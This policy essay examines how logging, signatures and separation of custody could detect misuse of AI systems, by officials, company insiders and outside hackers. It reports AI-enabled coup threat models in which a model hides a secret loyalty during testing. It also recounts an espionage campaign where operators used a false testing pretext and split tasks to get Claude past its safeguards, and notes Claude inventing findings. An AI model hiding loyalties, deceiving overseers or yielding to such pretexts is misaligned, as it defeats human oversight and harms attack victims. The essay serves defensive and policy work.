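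Making a system's prompt public has helped before. In February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI founder said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users could read Grok's prompt at the time, so they found the instruction there, and xAI removed it.

In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI again removed a directive from the system prompt (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). If the company had approved that directive in the normal way, an integrity check would have passed it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. Reviewers may therefore fail to foresee a new line's effect by reading it, so they also need to test it. xAI published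 a later correction on GitHub, and Willison (2025) points to a new line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, not on what earlier versions of Grok had said.

### Approval by more than one person

A stricter process would require two signatures for every new prompt, one from the author and one from someone on another team who has tested it. A separate service would add the prompt's hash to the approved list only after both had signed. If a prompt causes harm at night, one person should be able to restore the last approved version quickly, but not to introduce new wording.

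An employee acting alone would fail this two-signature check unless they could also alter the software that performs it. A chief executive is harder to stop because they may be able to instruct both signatories to sign. Even then, either signatory can refuse, and if neither does, the audit trail records the names of two people who know what happened.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

That protection disappears if AI systems replace the people who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could do this work instead, so a small group, or even one person, could take over a country without many supporters.

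They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty, which it would hide during testing and pass on to later models it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking or political strategy.

The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of April 2025, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to hand important work to AI. Davidson and colleagues think competition between companies reduces the danger but does not remove it. The likelihood of such a coup depends heavily on whether institutions keep enough people in positions where a refusal matters.

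A human assistant who receives an illegal order can remember it and testify. When the assistant is an AI, the audit trail may be the only evidence investigators have, and the person who gave the order may control that trail.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI companies to log their own staff's use of models and review the logs for attempts to insert secret loyalties or get round security. Reviewers should see each user's role and duties, since a request that is normal for one researcher may be odd for another. Sensitive work could go ahead by default and be checked later against the person's official duties. Alternatively, the model could refuse until several people have signed off, with more signatures required for projects that use a lot of computing power. Staff should be able to use models that lack safeguards only through an interface that records their use, or with permission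 from several people.

They also suggest taking a hash of each model straight after training, storing it in several safe places and regularly checking the model against it. This would reveal later tampering with the model, but not a secret loyalty trained into it before the hash was taken.

If a company considers a capability too dangerous to release, trusted parties should at least be able to monitor its use, and should receive the saved logs and transcripts. These parties could include the company's board, many of its employees, auditors, and legislators from different parties. Auditors should have enough access to verify that the shared information is accurate and that any redactions are justified. Legislative committees and courts would also need to supervise a central government project.

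### Objections to this kind of oversight

Monitoring cannot easily distinguish a plot from ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, and someone searching for software flaws may intend to exploit them or fix them. Even training a model with a hidden loyalty can be legitimate, because researchers need such models to test detection methods. Davidson and colleagues recommend later review partly for this reason, since some patterns emerge only over many sessions. But reviewers still have to judge what the user intended, and strict rules would slow honest researchers.

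Another difficulty is that transcripts about weapons or software vulnerabilities could help criminals and foreign governments, so each extra reader adds a risk. The proposed compromise is to give full records to a limited group and publish redacted versions. The public must then rely on that group to say whether the redactions hide a military secret or a crime.

If one project is far ahead of all others, the AI systems that audit its AI systems may come from the same project and share the same secret loyalty. A committee with the final say on how AI systems interpret their rules could also use that power to stage a coup. The proposed remedy is to divide authority among bodies that can check one another, which works only as long as they remain independent.

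Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could also abolish many of the safeguards. They reply that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms alone, that other powerful people would resist losing their access, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The last point is plausible for an opportunist, but it offers little reassurance about a leader who has already decided to act and has the authority to dismiss anyone who objects.

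### Logging when a government uses AI

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* applies the argument to the US government. It recommends keeping comprehensive logs of government AI use and giving them the legal status of federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would automatically flag suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies, such as a surveillance court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would get more capacity to examine national security uses of AI. Whistleblowers in secret programmes would have the right to speak to Congress.

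The post cites several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024 as an example of the human check that automation could remove. It also argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" and create records automatically. This argument is only partly convincing. Stated reasoning is weak evidence of why a model acted, and automatic records help only if somebody keeps them. The post notes that government contracts often require zero data retention.

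Legal status also does not determine who physically holds the logs. If the agency under suspicion holds them, a ban on deletion may not prevent it from deleting them, only make doing so a second offence.

### An official who can order the deletion

Suppose the head of a tax authority tells its AI agent on Monday to compile the tax records of forty journalists who have criticised the government. The work produces 120 log entries, numbered 5,001 to 5,120. On Tuesday the head orders the system administrator, a subordinate, to delete those entries and the files the agent compiled. What an investigator can find on Wednesday depends on the record-keeping arrangements in place before Monday.

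| Arrangement | What remains on Wednesday | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The authority keeps the only log | The administrator's memory | The administrator, by reporting the order |
| The same log, with a hash chain | Nothing more, if the administrator rebuilds the chain | The administrator |
| Deletion needs a second person's approval | Another person who knows about the order, and perhaps a signed approval | The second person, by refusing or reporting it |
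| An outside witness holds Monday evening's hash and entry count | Proof that the log has changed, but not what it contained | Someone with the power to demand an explanation |
| An independent audit office receives each entry as the software writes it | The order itself and a list of the records the agent read | The audit office, then a court or the legislature |

The witness can show that 120 entries are missing, but the official can blame a failed disk. Only the audit office's copy shows whose tax records the agent opened. Under this arrangement, called separation of custody, the people who use and run the system cannot delete the copy that another organisation holds. The office also needs a legal right to the raw entries. If it can ask only for a summary, the official's staff will choose what the summary includes.

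The official might switch off the connection on Monday before giving the order. If a short signal went out every minute, even when nobody was using the agent, the missing signals would expose this, as a missed hash publication would, but they would not show what the agent did in the meantime.

None of these arrangements forces anyone to investigate. If the audit office's director is loyal to the official, or the legislature ignores the director's findings, even complete evidence may change nothing for years. It could still matter after an election or a change of leadership, if it still exists. A log kept only for the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act would be gone long before a government with a four-year term left office.

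### How many organisations should hold a copy?

More copies make a record harder to destroy but easier to leak. Suppose each custodian has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure to destroy its copy and a 2% chance of leaking it. If *n* custodians hold full copies and act independently, then

*chance of losing the record = 0.2ⁿ*

*chance of a leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ*

Splitting the decryption key helps protect the log against both destruction and leaks. Five organisations each store an encrypted copy of the log and one share of the key, and any three shares together can open it. To destroy the record, the official has to get three organisations to discard their shares, and leaking it also requires three organisations to combine theirs.

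| Arrangement | Chance of losing the record | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation with a full copy | 20% | 2% |
| Three organisations with full copies | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Five organisations, any three of which can open the log | 5.8% | 0.008% |

The percentages are invented, and the assumption of independence is the weak point. If the official appoints the heads of all five organisations, pressure that works on one will probably work on the others, and the chance of losing the record could be close to 20% again. As with witnesses to a log, custodians with opposed interests are safer, such as a court, an opposition party and a foreign auditor. But classified records usually cannot go to a foreign auditor or an opposition politician without clearance.

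### Who can see what in a military deployment

Most of what the public knows about monitoring in classified settings comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal to supply its models to the Pentagon's classified networks. The deal rules out using them for mass surveillance inside the US, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI runs the safety software, including classifiers that it can update, and its employees with security clearance work with the government. The company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses these lines. If the government breaks the contract, OpenAI can terminate it.

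An auditor would need to know who keeps the logs, for how long, and whether OpenAI's cleared staff may read the prompts, but the announcement leaves this out. It also mentions no outside body with access to the logs.

The contract language also makes the monitoring difficult. It permits "all lawful purposes", and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A classifier might detect a request to follow a person's movements, but the text alone would not show whether that person was American or whether an official had a valid legal basis. That information has to come from the government, which may be the party under suspicion. An amendment of 2 March 2026 explicitly prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through bought personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need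 a separate agreement.

The Pentagon runs its own platform, GenAI.mil, for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says that three million civilian and military staff use it. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the platform in February, and that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified use at the end of August after months of security testing.

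The first row below draws on OpenAI's description. The other two follow mainly from who runs the software.

| Where the model runs | What the provider can see | What the government can see | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classified cloud service | At least the results of its classifiers | Its own users, their orders and their legal basis | The contract passages that OpenAI published |
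| A government platform connected to a provider's model | Requests that the platform forwards, perhaps without names | Which member of staff made each request | Announcements, and papers released after a lawsuit |
| The government's own machines | Nothing, unless the government sends records back | Whatever it chooses to record | Usually nothing without a leak or an official inquiry |

Outsiders have had trouble confirming even the terms of a contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes heavily redacted documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One version of OpenAI's contract included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it.

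The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on records about Anthropic, Google and xAI from the same effort. A digital signature on the final text, with a copy held by an independent party, could quickly settle which version is authentic, but it would not show how the military has used the model since.

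### What METR could and could not verify

Companies have begun to let outsiders examine their monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines Anthropic's account of the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions when the stakes are high. It concerns misbehaviour by models rather than people, but monitoring for either depends on good records of what the models do.

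The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August 2026 and called their work "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusions, but they could not compare the report with the underlying logs, so they could have missed an error or omission in Anthropic's account of its monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it. It redacted nothing, and after Anthropic commented, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes but kept all their conclusions.

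Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. It says it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors.

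The first results show that giving an assessor better access can leave readers with less evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

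Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors are ready for the task. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Access to raw records would not fix this, but it would help auditors check narrower claims, such as that two people approved every change to a system prompt last month, or that staff reviewed every serious alert within a day. Auditors can do this if the company has agreed to hand over the logs before anyone knows what they contain.

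## What can a determined outside user still hide?

An outside user can lie about what they want or work under another customer's name. They can also divide the work between providers, run a model on their own machines, or finish before anyone reads the alert. They cannot delete the provider's log or order an employee to delete it.

### A lie about the purpose

The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign made most of their requests openly but lied about their purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators who told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Companies do pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weak points, and the testers' requests look much like an attacker's. Even an exact record of the conversation therefore could not show whether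 the stated purpose was true. Splitting the attack into small jobs, as in the experiments on divided tasks, also helped to hide the hackers' purpose.

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at "a handful" of the roughly 30 targets.

The pretext worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggested that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining anything to a person. The targets were also odd for a testing firm. They included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A large firm might have clients like these, but it could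 produce a contract with each.

Investigators also could not trust every sign of guilt in the transcripts. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. When the model reports a successful break-in, investigators have reason to call the target, whose own records can show whether it happened.

### What verified access can confirm

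Providers now ask some customers to prove who they are before relaxing the safeguards on cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests, and Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic verifies some of what applicants tell it and accepts the rest without checking.

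| What Anthropic needs to know | What the applicant supplies |
|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | Government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
| Does the organisation exist? | Legal name, address and registration number |
| Do its testers have the skills? (Red Team) | Certifications, published work, accreditations or a redacted report, depending on the applicant |
| Does it protect its accounts? | A statement that the required controls are in place |
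| Did the owner of the systems approve each test? (in-house and government red teams) | A statement that someone with authority approves each test in advance |

The last row matters most for detecting a false purpose, but it relies on the applicant's own statement, so a verified tester can still attack a company that never hired them. The checks do make lying harder. A small testing firm that applies for Red Team Access without an established accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and evidence of recent work. These requirements would stop most impostors who want access quickly, but probably not an intelligence service that can set up a front company and wait.

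A criminal can also have genuine credentials. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a hacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies. The hacker had also broken into both companies and extorted them. Defense Access is open to bug bounty hunters, and a check of this hacker's record could have found genuine bounty payments.

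When a dishonest user passes verification, they still leave better evidence than an unverified user would. Anthropic requires members of its cyber verification programme to accept data retention and can withdraw their access, so a dishonest tester puts a real name and a business at risk, not just a disposable account. However, organisations exempt from retention on Anthropic's most capable models can use the programme internally with zero data retention. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed reasons for refusing an applicant, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give them access.

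OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access. Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's stated principle in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) is that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

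A provider could also check the purpose of each test. The owner of the systems would sign a statement giving the tester's name, the permitted addresses and the dates, and software would block tool calls to any other address. The operators of the 2025 campaign would have needed signed statements from about 30 organisations they were attacking. The check is much weaker if the customer's own software carries out the tool calls, as it did in that campaign, because the provider sees only the address that appears in the text.

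### A log that names the wrong customer

During one series of intrusions, hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service, continue an attack on a non-profit, and work on a website that sold stolen card details. Anthropic notes that criminals can sell stolen keys or use them for free computing, and that the keys also hide who is responsible, because the activity is "attributed to the credential's legitimate owner".

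Attribution failed here because a provider's log would have recorded the victim's key for each of these requests. Hash chains and outside witnesses would not have corrected the error, and they would have made a false accusation more convincing by giving investigators good reason to believe that nobody had altered the record.

Attackers often target AI accounts. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) mentions allegedly stolen login details for 20 million ChatGPT accounts in circulation. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'.

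Blending in defeats a simple check on volume. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant sends 4,000 requests on an average day, with a standard deviation of 300, and a thief adds 200 a day. No single day looks unusual. If the provider averages over *n* days and raises an alarm when the average is three standard errors too high, it needs

*n ≥ (3σ / δ)² = (3 × 300 / 200)² ≈ 20.3*

where *σ* is the normal daily variation and *δ* is the thief's daily traffic. That is 21 days, and longer if the insurer's business is growing anyway.

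Other changes in behaviour can show up much sooner. The insurer's application always sends the same system prompt from the same few servers, and its requests are about car repairs. A request that lacks that prompt's hash, comes from a new network and concerns a retail chain's login page is suspicious the first time it arrives. A thief who has also copied the application can imitate some of this, but the task is harder to disguise because the thief wants the key for something other than insurance claims. The provider must also record what is normal for each customer, which is easy for a claims assistant but difficult for a company whose 5,000 programmers use the model for many kinds of work.

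The insurer can point to requests that its application never sent, but a guilty customer can make the same claim after deleting the matching entries from the application's log. The claim is more credible if an outside witness held the latest hash of the insurer's log throughout those weeks. Even then, an employee could have used the company's key to call the provider without going through the application.

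Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage. Under Anthropic's verification programme, keys for Defense Access currently last at most seven days, and the tier will stop allowing them on 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends replacing them with short-lived tokens, issued after the customer's cloud system confirms the identity of the machine making the request. If the stolen key had expired after a week, the thieves would have lost access two weeks earlier, unless they could still reach the place where the company stored the next key. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, so a thief cannot log in with a stolen password alone.

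Neither measure protects a session that a criminal takes over after a genuine login. One fake reseller of Claude access installed software on its customers' computers that stole their credentials. Other criminals ran similar software that kept collecting new sessions after a victim had reset the account. Anthropic also found a group that sent people through a real identity check on a lookalike website and captured the verified session. A passed identity check therefore doesn't prove that the same person is using the account later.

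### Work spread over several providers

Anthropic acknowledges in its report on the 2025 campaign that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". The activist with the stolen keys used several AI models and had software agents check their findings. Another group stole one AI vendor's keys for several providers in a single intrusion, so the first provider to notice the abuse would have had evidence only about its own keys.

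A user can hide misuse by splitting it across providers. If a fraudster gets invoices from one company's model and photographs of dented cars from another's, each company can prove that its own log is complete, but neither log shows the fraud. Better logging at any one company would not fix this. To connect the two sets of requests, someone has to compare customers, payment details or methods across companies.

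The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only members may take part, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, so xAI and the Chinese developers are outside it.

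Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* gives security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols as examples of what members have exchanged. This helps a company recognise a method that a rival has already seen, but the company would not learn from it that a customer banned by that rival yesterday has just signed up. Cooperation on copied models may go further. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced plans to use the Forum to detect and publicly report Chinese efforts to copy their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank. All three lose money to this copying, so they have a stronger motive to share information about it than about fraud against somebody else's customers.

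Companies that exchange information about customers also take legal risks. Rivals that coordinate on which customers to serve may breach competition law, and a customer may sue over disclosed private data. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for information about cyber threats. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* lists an antitrust exemption, privacy protections and protection of legal privilege among the act's provisions.

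Congress renewed the Act in February 2026, but only until the end of September. A stopgap now keeps its protections in place until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Expiry would not forbid sharing, but it would affect the Act's explicit protections against lawsuits, antitrust claims and disclosure in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

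The Act deals with cybersecurity, so even with it in force, a provider that wants to warn rivals about a propagandist or an insurance fraudster has less protection. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

Some of these limits are justified, because most alerts on a large service are false. If every provider acted on every other provider's suspicions, a novelist wrongly banned by one company could lose access to all of them. Companies could reduce this harm by sharing only confirmed cases, along with the evidence and a way to appeal, but that takes time, and the misuser keeps working elsewhere in the meantime.

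Outsiders sometimes see the whole operation before any provider does. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russia's mercenaries. The user had been producing material that a radio station broadcast every day. The group had never seen Claude's records, which showed who was writing the scripts, but it could tell Anthropic where to look.

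### Models that run privately

When someone misuses a model on their own computers, its developer has no record of that use. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Developers permanently lose that control when they publish the weights. Theft of a closed model's weights has the same effect. The developer's access logs may show the theft, but not the thief's later prompts.

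How much this matters depends on how capable the available models are. A comparison from 16 October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July with the previous version, GLM-5.2, and six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

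In AISI's tests, safeguards did little to hinder the open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Price is not much of an obstacle either. According to AISI, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

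Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. In a result Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone doing this on private hardware would leave nothing in an AI provider's log, and the most direct remedy is for Mozilla to get updates to users faster.

An attack still has to reach a target, whose systems can log new administrator accounts, newly registered devices, unusual logins and bulk exports of mail, whichever model wrote the attacker's software. Anthropic's September report describes many such traces. One group changed the internet address settings of companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and another created a rogue administrator account on victims' websites. Anthropic also published network addresses and other signs of the attackers that organisations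 can search for in their logs.

Lists like these lose value quickly. Russian spies in the same report had AI agents test their malicious programs against security products, then modify and rebuild any that were caught until nothing detected them, so a fingerprint of last week's program may match nothing this week. Records of the attacker's actions stay useful as evidence for longer, because someone who wants to steal a mailbox has to read or export it in some form.

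The target's log will rarely show which model the attacker used, or whether they used one at all. Several operations per second suggests automation, but ordinary scripts are fast too. Investigators may learn more from the attacker's computers if the police seize them. In the 2025 campaign, Claude wrote structured notes on every password and stolen file so that operators could hand work over to one another, and a private model could produce the same notes. If the attacker rents hardware from a cloud company, that company may also have payment and network records.

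Context integrity checks work better here than usage logs because the defender runs them. If someone uses a private model to forge a garage's invoice for an insurance claim, the forgery still lacks the garage's signature, however well the model writes. This protects the insurer only if garages sign their invoices.

### Hours to break in and hours to respond

A provider can record misuse and attribute it to the right user, but read the record too late. Anthropic's September report describes hackers who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Others extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

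According to the 2025 report on the espionage campaign, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. The human operators spent 7 to 30 minutes on both stages together, mostly reviewing results and giving approval.

Suppose such an attack starts at 09:00 on a Monday, and each stage takes the middle of its range. The model breaks in by 11:30 and finishes copying at 15:30. The provider's software flags the session at 10:00, and an analyst needs ten minutes to read the session. The outcome depends mainly on how long the alert waits for an analyst. The flag and the waiting times are invented.

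| What happens to the alert | Model access ends | Copying already done |
|---|---|---|
| Software pauses the session at once | Monday 10:00 | None |
| An analyst opens it after two hours and bans the account | Monday 12:10 | 17% |
| An analyst opens it after four hours, then spends an hour asking the target whether it ordered a test | Monday 15:10 | 92% |
| It waits until the next morning | Tuesday 09:10 | All of it |

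The percentages assume a steady rate of copying. The timeline also leaves out the work between the two stages, collecting passwords and moving through the network, for which Anthropic gives no duration. A real defender would therefore have somewhat longer. In the third row, the analyst acts responsibly, but the false pretext still delays the provider by an hour, during which the attacker copies a quarter of the database.

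Anthropic took ten days to map the 2025 campaign and banned accounts as it found them. The report does not include the timing of the first ban, so it is unclear how long the attackers could continue after the investigation began.

Automatically pausing flagged sessions would interrupt some honest users. On the hypothetical service with 10 million daily sessions, pausing everything the first classifier flags would stop about 10,000 harmless sessions a day, while pausing only what the second stage keeps would stop about 100. A ten-minute pause seems acceptable for a genuine penetration tester, but at 3 a.m. it would require an analyst on duty to lift it. If the analyst arrives at nine, the tester would wait six hours, which is harder to justify.

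An attacker who is banned from using the model keeps any access they have to the victim's network. In the database example from 2025, Claude created an extra user account on the victim's system before downloading the results, so the operators could have returned without Claude. The provider therefore has to warn the victim as well as ban the attacker, and the victim's staff have to act on the warning.

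### Is stopping misuse at the model worth the effort?

In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Rescorla (2026) argues that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". Rescorla considers the safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and describes an arms race between attack and defence. Sophisticated users can also turn to open models, which are already good enough for many purposes. Rescorla therefore argues that policy should concentrate on downstream effects, such as break-ins or fraud.

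Much of the evidence supports this. The spies in 2025 persuaded Claude to act against its training, and the thieves in 2026 used other people's keys. But preventing misuse is a demanding standard, and providers that fall short of it can still help by banning accounts, delaying an operation, and giving evidence to victims and the police.

A ban costs the misuser whatever it takes to regain access. If a new account costs *c* and lasts *L* days before the provider finds it, the misuser pays

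*c / L*

per day. With an invented price of $50, an account that lasts three weeks costs about $2.40 a day, and one that lasts a single day costs $50. A petty fraudster might give up at that price, while an intelligence service would not notice it. For the service, the larger cost is probably the exposure of its methods and targets, which Anthropic's investigators passed to authorities and some of the affected organisations.

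Criminals' behaviour suggests that they find access to the best closed models worth the effort to obtain. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The group would have had little reason to try if open models had served it equally well. The use of stolen keys is weaker evidence, because they are attractive anyway when someone else pays the bill and takes the blame.

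The delay before open models match closed ones can help people who have never dealt with an AI provider. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equivalent tools without safeguards. Six or seven months is enough time to update a browser, but many hospitals and factories run equipment that takes years to replace.

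Rescorla's conclusion is strongest for abilities that open models already have. If a provider blocks a request for such help, the user may just download a free model, and the money spent on blocking would do more good if spent on the target's own monitoring. For abilities that only closed models have, the provider's records and bans are still among the few obstacles to an attacker. Which abilities these are keeps changing as open models catch up.
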